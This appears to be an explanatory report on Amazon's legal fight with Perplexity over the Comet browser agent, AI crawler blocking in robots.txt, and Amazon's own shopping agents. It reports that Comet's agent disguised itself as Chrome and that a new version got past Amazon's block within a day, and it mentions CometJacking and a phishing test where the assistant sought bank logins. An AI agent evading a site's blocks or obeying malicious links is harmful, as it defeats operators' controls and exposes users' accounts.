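The dispute began before Comet, with Buy with Pro, a feature Perplexity offered in late 2024 that placed Amazon orders through a few accounts that Perplexity ran. This could complicate returns, because the order was in Perplexity's account and not the buyer's. Amazon complained on 19 November 2024. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), the letter Amazon's outside lawyers sent almost a year later, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

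Comet came out in July 2025 and worked differently. Its built-in assistant shopped in the customer's own Amazon account, using the customer's own login. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives the dates of what followed, as Amazon set them out in its complaint:

- On 4 August 2025, Amazon told Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, that agents had to identify themselves and that Comet's agent was not welcome. Shevelenko replied that Comet was not "agentic".
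- On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier against the agent. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.
- On 12 and 29 September, Amazon raised the matter with Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive.
- On 2 October, Perplexity made Comet free for everyone. Until then it had cost $200 a month.

All of this is Amazon's account. The matching user agent string is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Comet and Chrome are both built on Chromium, and some other Chromium browsers also identify themselves as Chrome. The 20 August update is stronger evidence against Perplexity if Amazon is right about its purpose.

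Kaba sent the letter on 31 October and gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, 3 November, to comply. Amazon sued on 4 November. It asked for a preliminary injunction the same day, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. Amazon also wanted a permanent ban, the destruction of any data the agent had collected, a list of every Amazon account it had entered, and damages. It put its losses at well over $260,000.

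### What the two companies argued

Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify the agent, and accept Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. The reasoning was that Amazon can only monitor or restrict an agent it can recognise. But once Comet identified itself, Amazon could block it with a single rule. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have allowed this.

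On security, Kaba cited published research on Comet. In an attack called CometJacking, one click on a malicious link could let an attacker use the assistant to steal data. In another test, Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the fake site and asked its user for bank login details. These are serious flaws in a browser that people use to log in to shops, but Kaba's letter gives no example of an Amazon customer who had lost money or data because of them.

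Amazon's argument about customer experience is weaker. Kaba wrote that Comet "may not select the best price, delivery method, or recommendations", but did not say how often it got them wrong. The only concrete example is that Comet didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already being prepared. A customer might reasonably give that up to save ten minutes of shopping. Amazon also said in the complaint that it has to filter out ads shown to agents before it bills advertisers, who pay to reach people.

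Amazon also presented the matter to the court as a break-in. *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, quotes Amazon's statement that trespass is no less unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick".

Perplexity answered in a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation". It defined bullying as large corporations using "legal threats and intimidation to block innovation and make life worse for people". Perplexity argued that Comet is the user's own assistant and that users have the right to choose their assistant. It said Amazon should welcome easier shopping because it brings more sales, and that Amazon objects only because an assistant doesn't look at ads. According to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, Perplexity made the same charge on appeal, arguing that Amazon wanted to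 promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads.

On security, Perplexity replied that Comet stores logins only on the user's device. This addresses the complaint about passwords but not the one about other account data, because the assistant sends Perplexity's servers screenshots of the browser window as it works, including any order history shown there.

Neither side's motives settle the legal question. Perplexity could have broken computer law even if Amazon is protecting its ad sales and Perplexity is right about consumer choice.

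### Two questions in one statute

In the earlier coffee filter example, a customer with a valid Amazon account might tell Comet to use that account to buy the filter, even though Amazon has told Perplexity to stay out. The question is whether anyone would then have accessed Amazon's computers without authorization.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, lists what a company must show to win a civil claim of this type under the CFAA:

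- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
- The defendant had no authorization, or went beyond it.
- The defendant obtained information from a protected computer as a result.
- The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon easily met the loss threshold by counting the hours its engineers had spent tracing and blocking Comet. The dispute was about the first two items, access and authorization. The one who "accessed" Amazon's computers could be either the customer or Perplexity, and the power to authorize that access could belong to the customer, who holds the account, or to Amazon, which owns the machines.

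If the customer is the one accessing Amazon's site, Perplexity needs no permission. If Perplexity is accessing it, the outcome depends on whether the customer can authorize that access over Amazon's objection.

### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted the injunction. She treated Perplexity as the party accessing the accounts and decided that it needed Amazon's permission. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), an agent that keeps accessing a website after the operator has forbidden it may break the law even with the user's consent.

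The main support for this was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures ran a service that collected people's social network accounts in one place, and its users had given it access to their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked the service. Power Ventures continued to access the accounts, and the court held that this was access without authorization. Kaba had cited the case in the letter to Perplexity. In both disputes, a company acting with its users' permission received a written warning, was blocked and got around the block.

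Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation of the CFAA and of California's equivalent law. MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026) reports that Amazon met all four parts of the test for an injunction, including a threat of irreparable harm. The order barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating Amazon accounts for them. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained.

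The injunction never took effect because judges paused it during the appeal, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) confirms. Chesney first suspended it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. Before the week ended, two Ninth Circuit judges, Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay, extended the pause, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported. The pause lasted until the appeal was over, so Rijo's statement that the injunction had kept Comet out of Amazon accounts is wrong.

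### The appeal court's answer

Groups from outside the retail industry also took sides in the appeal. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the browser maker Mozilla and three other organisations backed Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group of publishers, supported Amazon.

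At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a decades-old law (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*). The three-judge panel threw out the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, which determines in three steps who accesses the computer.

The panel began with the word "whoever" in the CFAA, which applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorization. US law defines that word to include individuals and companies. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's conclusion about Comet's assistant: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool". Since a tool can't be the one who accesses a computer under the CFAA, either the user or Perplexity must be.

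The panel then took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court read the word to mean entering a computer system or a particular part of one.

Last, the panel looked at which machine contacts Amazon. Comet runs on the user's own computer, where it requests pages from Amazon's server and displays them. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next, and the browser carries them out. EFF and its allies stressed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the panel found this consistent with both companies' descriptions. It concluded that the user entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not by itself amount to entry by Perplexity.

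This also separated the case from *Power Ventures*, since the panel did not think that Perplexity was entering anything.

The CFAA is a law about entry, and someone who gives a visitor directions by phone has not entered the building, however detailed the directions are. The distinction therefore holds even though Perplexity's servers choose the next click and the customer may not be watching. The panel was also wary of Amazon's argument because the CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a ground for lawsuits, so a broad reading could have made criminals of ordinary people who use agents. Under the rule of lenity, courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour.

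Amazon's claim under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act failed in the same way. That law defines access more widely, to include causing input to a computer, and it also covers a person who causes unauthorized access through someone else. The panel still held that the law applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. This half of the opinion is less convincing, because a company whose servers supply every instruction seems to cause the access, even if it never accesses Amazon's computers itself.

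Because the user was the one accessing Amazon's site, the panel didn't have to decide whether a site's refusal outweighs a customer's consent. Chesney had concluded that it does, but that conclusion lost its effect along with the injunction. The panel did not adopt the opposite rule, and no appeals court has held that customers may authorize an agent over a shop's objection.

The panel also disagreed with Chesney about the wider interests at stake. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". McCarthy, who had called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort", was pleased with the result but described the new opinion as narrow.

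### A refused rehearing and a new complaint

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. In its petition, which MLex (2026) summarised on 18 August, Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" and should set the terms on which these agents enter their sites. It also argued that the panel should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and followed *Power Ventures*.

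Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit for an en banc review, meaning one by a larger group of the court's judges. It thought the case deserved one because there are so few rulings on agents that this one could "occupy the field", according to *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported the next day.

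The lawsuit continued because the appeal concerned only the injunction. The panel found that Amazon was unlikely to win its computer crime claims on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to the district court. Amazon can still try to strengthen that evidence.

On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint, the latest known step in the case. Constantin reported that it accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The disputed statement is most likely that those servers never contact Amazon's directly, though this is a guess. If Amazon could prove that they do, it would undercut the factual basis of the August ruling and make the case look much more like *Power Ventures*. The amended complaint also relies on contract law, which the appeal hadn't tested.

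### What Amazon can still do

The panel explicitly limited its decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It confined the holding to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to Comet's assistant on the evidence it had seen. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, and gave tort claims (civil claims for harm) as an example.

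In a footnote, the panel added that Amazon can still control access to its site "via private terms of service for its users". The warnings that Muse and Grok Bot users saw in the following weeks fit this, since they reminded customers of the Conditions of Use and didn't mention computer crime.

Suing Perplexity for breach of contract is harder than warning a customer, because the Conditions of Use are a contract with the customer who shops through Comet, not with Perplexity. Amazon could argue that Perplexity accepted the terms when it ran its own Amazon accounts in 2024, or that it broke its November 2024 promise to keep agents out. Amazon could also bring a tort claim, arguing that Perplexity induces customers to breach their contracts. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog with his own comments, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won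 on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets. As with Comet, the customers seem to have operated the software.

Goldman also asks what the ruling means for users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon's computers, Amazon might bring its computer crime claims against them. The panel's concern about criminal liability for users suggests that a court would be reluctant to accept those claims. Amazon would also have to sue its own customers, when it could close their accounts instead.

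Amazon does not need a court's permission to block an agent, whatever happens to these claims. A website's owner can refuse requests from any program it recognises, and no judge in this case was asked to stop Amazon from doing so. The law matters when a block fails, as Amazon's block on Comet did within a day in August 2025. Each further round of detection and evasion would have taken more of Amazon's engineering time. An injunction would have ended this cycle, because a company that violates a court order faces penalties for contempt.

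A broad reading of the CFAA also gives a website more than the power to block. Discussing a ruling in Ryanair's suit against Booking.com, EFF argued that a company that disliked what a researcher was doing on its site could not only ban the researcher but also make further use a crime by sending a letter withdrawing permission. Chesney's reading would have given Amazon a similar power over Perplexity. The August ruling removed that power, at least for agents that work as Comet does, but Amazon can still ban them.

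The panel lifted an order against Perplexity, but it did not require Amazon to show Comet a page, sell it anything or leave Comet users' accounts open. It is therefore misleading to say the ruling lets Perplexity shop on Amazon.

### Why Grok Bot is not in the same position

Amazon could likewise keep blocking Grok Bot even if a court found that SpaceX had broken no computer crime law by sending it into a customer's account. To get the block lifted, a customer would need some other law that requires a shop to serve the customer's chosen software, and the Ninth Circuit didn't identify one because nobody had asked it to.

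SpaceX would not be certain to win such a case either. Writing about Muse, Manic said that Amazon could no longer use the CFAA, which goes further than the ruling. Rijo wrote, more accurately, that Amazon can't rely on computer crime law against agents that run on a shopper's own machine. Comet runs there, but Grok Bot's browser normally runs in Cursor's cloud and Muse's runs in Meta's, so the agent's maker provides the computer that contacts Amazon. Wilson Sonsini concluded that companies that build agents should avoid connecting directly from their own servers to the sites their users visit.

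SpaceX would have a reasonable defence. Each user gets a separate cloud computer and tells the Bot what to do on it, so one could see the machine as the user's own rented remote computer. Goldman mentions a copyright case that supports this view. Cablevision let its customers record television on equipment at the company's premises, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. A court might reason the same way about a user who tells a Bot to buy a coffee filter. However, Grok Bot keeps working after the user has closed the laptop, and by November SpaceX's software could fill in the password without the user. Both facts give SpaceX a larger part in the login than Perplexity had, if Perplexity's account of how Comet stores passwords is right.

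No source mentions a lawsuit by Amazon against SpaceX, and Amazon may not need one. If the Bot follows SpaceX's policy of handing a blocked step back to the user, Amazon's block will work without a court order. If SpaceX instead released a version that got around the block, as Perplexity allegedly did in August 2025, it would take a bigger legal risk than Perplexity did, because the requests would come from SpaceX's own systems.

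## How Amazon turned away crawlers from OpenAI, Google and others

Comet and Muse did not identify themselves by a name that Amazon could list in robots.txt. Many other AI programs do, and Amazon has asked more and more of them to stay out. Manic downloaded the file on 22 September 2026, two days after Amazon blocked Muse. According to TwojePC's *Sklep zablokował agenta AI* (2026), a Polish article that draws on Manic's analysis, the file had 101 entries, and 100 of them closed the entire site to the program they named. The remaining entry is probably the asterisk one, which sets narrower limits for all other programs. Some of the 100 may have nothing to do with AI.

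### How the list grew

Amazon's first known rule against an AI crawler blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. OpenAI announced GPTBot on 7 August 2023, and within two weeks Amazon, CNN and *The New York Times* had all blocked it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle* (2025). By 2025, more than 35% of leading websites blocked it. That summer, Amazon began blocking other companies' programs too.

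| Seen in the file by | Programs | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Programs for Anthropic's Claude, Perplexity and Google's Project Mariner | The Information |
| 21 August 2025 | Six more, including some from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral | Juozas Kaziukėnas |
| 14 November 2025 (probably) | OpenAI's ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot | Juozas Kaziukėnas |
| 22 September 2026 | Google's GoogleAgent-Shopping | Manic |
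| 16 October 2026 | Anthropic's Claude-User | 字母榜 |

A robots.txt file doesn't record when each line was added, so any of these rules could be older than the date in the table. Claude-User may have been among the Claude programs that Amazon barred by July 2025, and GoogleAgent-Shopping may have been one of the additions that August.

Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, found both of the larger updates in 2025. In August he wrote on LinkedIn that Amazon was "desperately trying to stop AI companies from training models on its data". He thought it was too late because the data was already in the datasets that ChatGPT and others use. Modern Retail checked Walmart's and eBay's files at the time and found no new rules against AI bots.

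In November Kaziukėnas posted a screenshot of the two new OpenAI rules. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) confirmed the rules on 21 November. If an image in Stan Ventures' *Amazon blocks more OpenAI crawlers as AI shopping surges* (2025) is that screenshot, the rules were at least a week old by then. The image's file name, 1763147640104, looks like a timestamp in milliseconds since the start of 1970, which would be 19:14 UTC on 14 November.

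Amazon changed the file before OpenAI released Shopping Research, a ChatGPT feature for comparing products. The launch therefore can't have triggered the rules, although TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* presents them as Amazon's response to it.

### What each kind of exclusion costs a customer

*AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) explains that AI companies often publish a separate name for each job their programs do. A website can therefore block the program that gathers training data and still admit the one that answers users' questions.

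Amazon offers other websites the same choice about its own programs. A site can separately refuse Amazonbot, which may collect training data; Amzn-SearchBot, which builds a search index; and Amzn-User. Amazon refuses OpenAI's training, search and live-fetching programs in its own store.

That seems to be rare among shops, at least in Poland. A survey in TwojePC's article found that 48 of 282 Polish online shops barred at least one AI bot. All 48 barred a training crawler, but only two barred the crawlers that AI assistants use for search.

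How much the customer loses depends on the task. One example is the person mentioned earlier who needs a coffee machine filter for under $20.

Amazon bars crawlers that collect training data, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. A chatbot that answers from its training data might therefore not know that a newly released filter fits the machine. This is a small loss, since the manufacturer and other shops probably publish the same information. Amazon's customer reviews are harder to replace, but if Kaziukėnas is right, the older ones are already in the training data.

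TechRadar reported that ChatGPT could no longer read Amazon's product pages, prices, specifications or reviews. If a customer asks ChatGPT where a filter is cheapest, it might therefore recommend one for $17 from another shop when Amazon has the same one for $12. OpenAI's economists put the number of shopping questions at around 50 million a day, according to Modern Retail, so even occasional mistakes like this would affect many people.

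TechRadar's "can no longer" is too strong if robots.txt is the only obstacle. OAI-SearchBot builds an index in advance, and OpenAI says a site that blocks it won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except perhaps as a bare link. ChatGPT-User instead fetches a page when someone asks about it. TwojePC reports that the companies running such on-demand programs reserve the right to let them ignore robots.txt.

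The rule against OAI-SearchBot may therefore have the greater effect. TwojePC cites the server logs of a large shop, which received 7,050 visits to product pages from ChatGPT. OAI-SearchBot had fetched the page at some point before 92.8% of those visits, while ChatGPT-User had fetched it within the hour before only 6.5% of them. The logs cover only one shop and don't prove which copy of a page ChatGPT used for its answer.

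In the shopping case, the customer wants the agent to buy the filter. Amazon's list includes GoogleAgent-Shopping and Project Mariner, a Google agent that operates a browser. If Google's agent follows the file, the customer has to order from Amazon by hand or let the agent buy elsewhere. Ordering one filter by hand takes a few minutes, but someone who wanted an agent to watch a price for weeks and buy when it fell would lose most of the benefit.

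### What Amazon has done about OpenAI's and Google's agents

News reports differ on whether Amazon has blocked these two companies' shopping agents or only plans to. TechSpot's September headline described a plan, but its article said Amazon "is actively working to block" them, without citing a statement from Amazon to that effect. 字母榜 reported in October that Amazon had already blocked them, then immediately listed the names in robots.txt.

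Much of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "block". Amazon had listed both companies' programs in its robots.txt before TechSpot wrote about a plan, but refusing an agent at the server is a separate step.

The evidence for that step comes from users. The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), linked to posts on X about three agents that couldn't use Amazon: one from a company called Instinct, SpaceX's Grok, and OpenAI's Dots. Each post's ID gives its time, by the same calculation that dates Musk's posts:

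- Instinct: 2 October, 14:32 UTC
- Grok: 15 October, 03:21 UTC
- Dots: 15 October, 17:50 UTC

The Grok post about the block came more than two and a half hours before Musk's 05:57 promise to cover losses, so the promise can't have provoked the block.

The Dots complaint came less than fifteen hours after the Grok one. Amazon may have tightened a general filter around that time and caught both agents. Or the Dots user may have been blocked for days and posted about it only once Grok Bot was in the news. One post per agent is too little evidence to decide between these explanations, but the Dots report counts against the idea that Amazon was targeting SpaceX in particular.

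None of the three posts is about a Google agent. The public evidence that Amazon excluded Google consists of Amazon's robots.txt file and news reports that give no further detail.

### Talks, but no known deal

On an earnings call in autumn 2025, Jassy said that Amazon was "having conversations" with outside shopping agents and expected to "find ways to partner" over time. He also complained that many agents got prices, delivery times and stock levels wrong.

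The complaint is hard to reconcile with the rules that Kaziukėnas found in November, because an agent that can't open the product page is more likely to quote an old price. Amazon could solve this by supplying live prices directly to companies it has a contract with, which would also let it choose the companies and set the conditions. Eric Seufert, an analyst quoted by PPC Land, predicted in August 2025 that shopping by agents would develop through narrow partnerships like these, on terms that favour the shops.

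In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether Amazon would follow Walmart and sell through ChatGPT. Altman said he had no idea but added, "If I were them, I would fight back."

A year later Amazon was still turning away outside agents. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots agents pay for purchases, for a limited number of American ChatGPT Pro subscribers (Slashdot, *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You*, 2026). Four days later Jassy told a Semafor conference that Amazon had not permanently ruled out allowing outside agents. *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (IT之家, 2026) reports that his condition was a good experience for the customer. He had set the same condition in 2025, and he has not said publicly how an agent could show that it meets it.

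On 10 November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) still included Amazon among the shops that block agents. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) did the same on 27 November, though it used the phrase "blocks or limitations". By early December there was no report of a deal that would let OpenAI's or Google's agents buy from Amazon's store.

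### Does the list include a SpaceX program?

Published accounts of the file give the exact names of fewer than ten of the 100 excluded programs. None of those belongs to SpaceX or xAI, but more than 90 names are unreported, so the file may still exclude one of their programs. The file is public, and anyone can check by searching it for "grok" and "xai".

A match for "GrokBot" might not refer to the shopping agent. AI Crawler Check's *GrokBot*, an entry in an online directory of bots, gives "GrokBot" as the user agent of xAI's crawler, which gathers pages for training and for current information. The crawler is a different program from the shopping agent, though their names differ only by a space. The directory is also a weak source because it leaves the field for the bot's operator blank.

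If Amazon's file does list GrokBot, Amazon has asked xAI's crawler to stay out, as it has asked OpenAI's and Anthropic's. That wouldn't necessarily mean Amazon has asked the shopping agent to stay out too. Grok Bot works through a browser and might never read the file or identify itself as GrokBot.

Even an entry that clearly referred to the shopping agent would not explain what happened on 15 October, because Amazon's servers must have recognised the agent some other way, then stopped it and shown the warning.

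If no SpaceX program is on the list, that wouldn't cast doubt on the block, because Amazon blocked Muse, which had no entry in the file. Amazon might also object to SpaceX's crawlers but not know the names they use.

The date Amazon added GrokBot to the file could be more useful than the entry itself. If Amazon added it before the shopping agent came out in August 2026, the rule can't have been aimed at the agent. If the name first appeared in mid-October, Amazon was probably paying attention to SpaceX specifically. Archived copies of the file from before and after 15 October could show which happened.

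## Amazon's own shopping agents and its advertising income

Customers who want an AI to shop on Amazon can use Amazon's own assistant. The company launched a shopping assistant called Rufus in February 2024 and merged it with its voice assistant, Alexa+, on 13 May 2026. The merged assistant, Alexa for Shopping, is free to Amazon's customers in the United States. They don't need a Prime membership or an Echo speaker (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026).

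### What Alexa for Shopping does

Much of what Amazon's shopping agent does is help customers choose products. Amazon listed features such as product comparisons, a year of price history and answers to questions such as when the customer last ordered batteries. The agent can also act alone. A customer can tell it to buy some headphones once they are 30% off, and it will keep checking the price, then order them with the default payment method. For routine shopping, it can refill the basket every month and leave the customer to check out.

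By 29 October, Amazon had extended the assistant to more than 100 everyday actions, including skipping a subscription delivery and tracking a refund. Amazon's published examples don't include filing a return, which one Grok Bot user had asked a Bot to do.

Alexa for Shopping is less useful for finding a product at a lower price in another shop. Its shopping guides compare prices across the web, but it links to other shops only for goods that Amazon's store doesn't sell. Musk had suggested that Grok Bot might find lower prices elsewhere, and a shop has little reason to offer an assistant that does that.

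More than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025. In May, GeekWire's *Amazon unifies Alexa+ and Rufus as AI rivals move into online shopping* (2026) reported that Rufus's monthly users had risen more than 115% in a year. After the October earnings call, the headline of Constantin's report put Alexa for Shopping's users at 400 million. Some of that growth may come from a change in the search bar. Customers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but Alexa for Shopping's answers appear by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Someone who types a question into the search bar as usual may now count as a user.

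Amazon (2026) credited Rufus with nearly $12 billion in "incremental annualized sales", meaning sales Amazon would not otherwise have made. It didn't explain how it calculated this figure. People often open a shopping assistant because they are about to buy something, so it is hard to tell how many would have bought it anyway.

### How Buy for Me buys from another shop

In April 2025, Amazon began testing Buy for Me, which sends an Amazon agent to another retailer's website. It is now part of Alexa for Shopping. Suppose the coffee filter isn't on sale at Amazon but its manufacturer sells it online. According to Amazon, the purchase works like this:

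1. The customer searches in the Amazon app. A separate part of the results shows products from other shops.
2. The customer taps the filter, which opens a product page inside the Amazon app.
3. The customer presses "Buy for Me" and confirms the address, tax, shipping fee and payment method on an Amazon checkout page.
4. Amazon's agent goes to the manufacturer's website and completes the checkout there, using the customer's name, address and payment details, which Amazon supplies in encrypted form.
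5. The manufacturer confirms the order by email, sends the filter and handles any return. The customer can track the order in the Amazon app.

The customer never leaves Amazon, and the manufacturer gets an order from someone who may never have visited its website.

Amazon says that it can't see a customer's previous or separate orders at the shop where Buy for Me makes a purchase. This suggests that, unlike Grok Bot and Muse, Buy for Me doesn't log in to the customer's account there, and so has no password to store.

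Buy for Me is part of Shop Direct, a programme Amazon launched in February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Streamlines Direct Sales for Merchants*. Shop Direct lists other shops' products on Amazon. Every listing can link to the merchant's own site, and some also have the Buy for Me button. Amazon reported that the number of products with the button had grown from 65,000 at launch to over half a million. In March 2026, Amazon said that Shop Direct had over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, and that Buy for Me worked for tens of millions of those products (PPC Land, 2026).

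These figures count listings, not purchases. EMARKETER's *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales* adds that Amazon had sent customers to merchants' sites "millions of times". If that means fewer than 50 million, most of the listings had never sent anyone to the merchant. By November, Amazon was claiming that tens of millions of customers had discovered hundreds of millions of products through the programme. Schock (2026) reported this claim in *Amazon Shop Direct* but couldn't verify it. A customer can "discover" a product by scrolling past it. Amazon hasn't published the number of Buy for Me orders.

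### Merchants who had not signed up

Around Christmas 2025, Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business, noticed a run of orders from email addresses made up of gibberish followed by "buyforme.amazon". Burzio didn't sell on Amazon, but Amazon had copied her product listings and was buying from her on its customers' behalf. She told Bloomberg that she didn't mind the extra customers at first (*Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Then the complaints started, because the listings, which an AI tool had written, didn't always match what she sold.

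字母榜 retells one such mix-up from the investigation, almost certainly at Burzio's business. The shop sold a small stress ball, but Amazon displayed a larger one that the shop had never stocked. Customers who received the small ball asked for refunds, and the owner had to explain that she had sent what the order specified and that Amazon's listing was wrong.

The shop lost time and possibly money over a mistake its owner had no part in. Amazon's agent had filled in the checkout form correctly, but the customer had chosen from a page that the owner hadn't written and might not have known existed.

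Other merchants had similar complaints. One, named Chua, told Modern Retail that Amazon had turned merchants "against our will" into drop shippers, sellers who send out goods for another shop's customers. The Decoder reported that Amazon had illustrated one of Chua's vinyl stickers with a picture of trousers. Another shop, Mochi Kids, heard from a wholesale partner whose contract bans the sale of its products on Amazon. Buy for Me can therefore make a shop appear to have broken a contract when it hasn't.

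Chua's survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent. Burzio's case was therefore not a one-off, but the survey can't show how common the problem was, because merchants with a grievance were more likely to answer. By March, the programme covered more than 400,000 merchants, and Amazon hasn't said how many had agreed beforehand.

Amazon replied that taking part was optional and that it had received positive feedback, according to GeekWire's *Why some independent brands are upset with Amazon’s new ‘Buy for Me’* (2026). Merchants could opt out at any time. Amazon also said the programme helped independent shops reach more customers, which is plausible because Burzio got orders she wouldn't otherwise have had.

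Amazon has since made it easier for merchants to sign up. From March 2026 they could supply their own product data through outside catalogue services, which keep prices and stock up to date. In November Amazon opened a free portal where merchants can confirm that they own a website, share a catalogue and see which products are live. For merchants who take part, better data should prevent mistakes like the stress ball. Amazon hasn't said that it has stopped listing merchants who never signed up.

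### Does Amazon follow its own rule?

When Amazon blocked Muse, it said apps that buy for customers should be open about it and respect a shop's choice not to take part. Critics had accused Amazon of breaking that principle itself well before Muse existed. Kaziukėnas, the analyst who tracked Amazon's robots.txt file, pointed out that Amazon was suing Perplexity for something very similar to Buy for Me, according to Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*. IBTimes UK's *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy* made the same accusation more bluntly.

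The two programs differ in ways that help Amazon on some points and hurt it on others.

| | Muse on Amazon | Buy for Me on other shops |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to the shop | None, according to Amazon | None, according to the merchants who complained |
| When the shop objects | Meta refused to leave | Amazon lets merchants opt out |
| How the shop can recognise the agent | Muse gave no name, according to Amazon | By the buyforme.amazon email address on the order |
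| Customer's account at the shop | Muse logs in to it | Amazon's agent apparently doesn't |
| Where the customer sees the product | Usually on Amazon's own page | On a page that Amazon made |

Amazon's best defence is that merchants who object can leave Shop Direct, whereas Meta kept Muse on Amazon after Amazon had asked it to stop. If the same opt-out rule applied to every shop, Amazon would still be entitled to turn Muse away, because it had opted out. The email address also lets merchants spot Buy for Me orders, and Amazon's agent doesn't seem to keep anyone's login.

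This defence doesn't justify the lack of advance notice. Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it about Muse, yet Burzio learned about Buy for Me from her own orders. 字母榜 objects that letting merchants opt out is different from asking them first. An opt-out is also much less useful to a small shop than to Amazon, which has engineers who study its traffic. A stationery seller has to notice odd email addresses, find out what they mean and then write to Amazon, after the first customers have already complained.

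Buy for Me is also more intrusive than Muse in one respect. It publishes a second version of other retailers' catalogues, with mistakes that weren't in the originals, and Muse doesn't do this with Amazon's catalogue.

The charge of a double standard is fair in that Amazon lists merchants without asking them first, but it is mostly unfair about what happens after a refusal. Amazon could answer most of the charge by asking before it lists them, though this would shrink the catalogue, perhaps by a lot.

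Amazon does allow outside AI tools when it has arranged the connection itself. On 23 September, three days after it blocked Muse, it announced a plugin that lets merchants use its Seller Assistant inside other companies' AI tools, including a beta version for Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant*). This fits Amazon's claim that it objects to uninvited agents, not to outside AI in general. But the plugin is for sellers, and Amazon has announced nothing comparable for shoppers.

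### What an agent could cost Amazon in advertising

Amazon's advertising revenue rose from $56.2 billion in 2024 to $68.6 billion in 2025, when it made up just under a tenth of the company's total sales. Amazon's North American and international businesses, which include the stores and the ads, made about $34.4 billion in operating profit in 2025, half of what the ads brought in. Without the ads, those businesses would probably have lost money, though Amazon doesn't publish what the ads cost to run.

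Merchants pay for a good position in Amazon's search results. Someone who searches for a coffee filter sees paid listings among the ordinary ones and may click on one, or also buy a descaler because it was advertised next to the filter. A shopping agent told to buy a specific model for at most $20 is less likely to respond to these ads. If it has a link to the right product, it can go there directly and may see hardly any ads before checkout.

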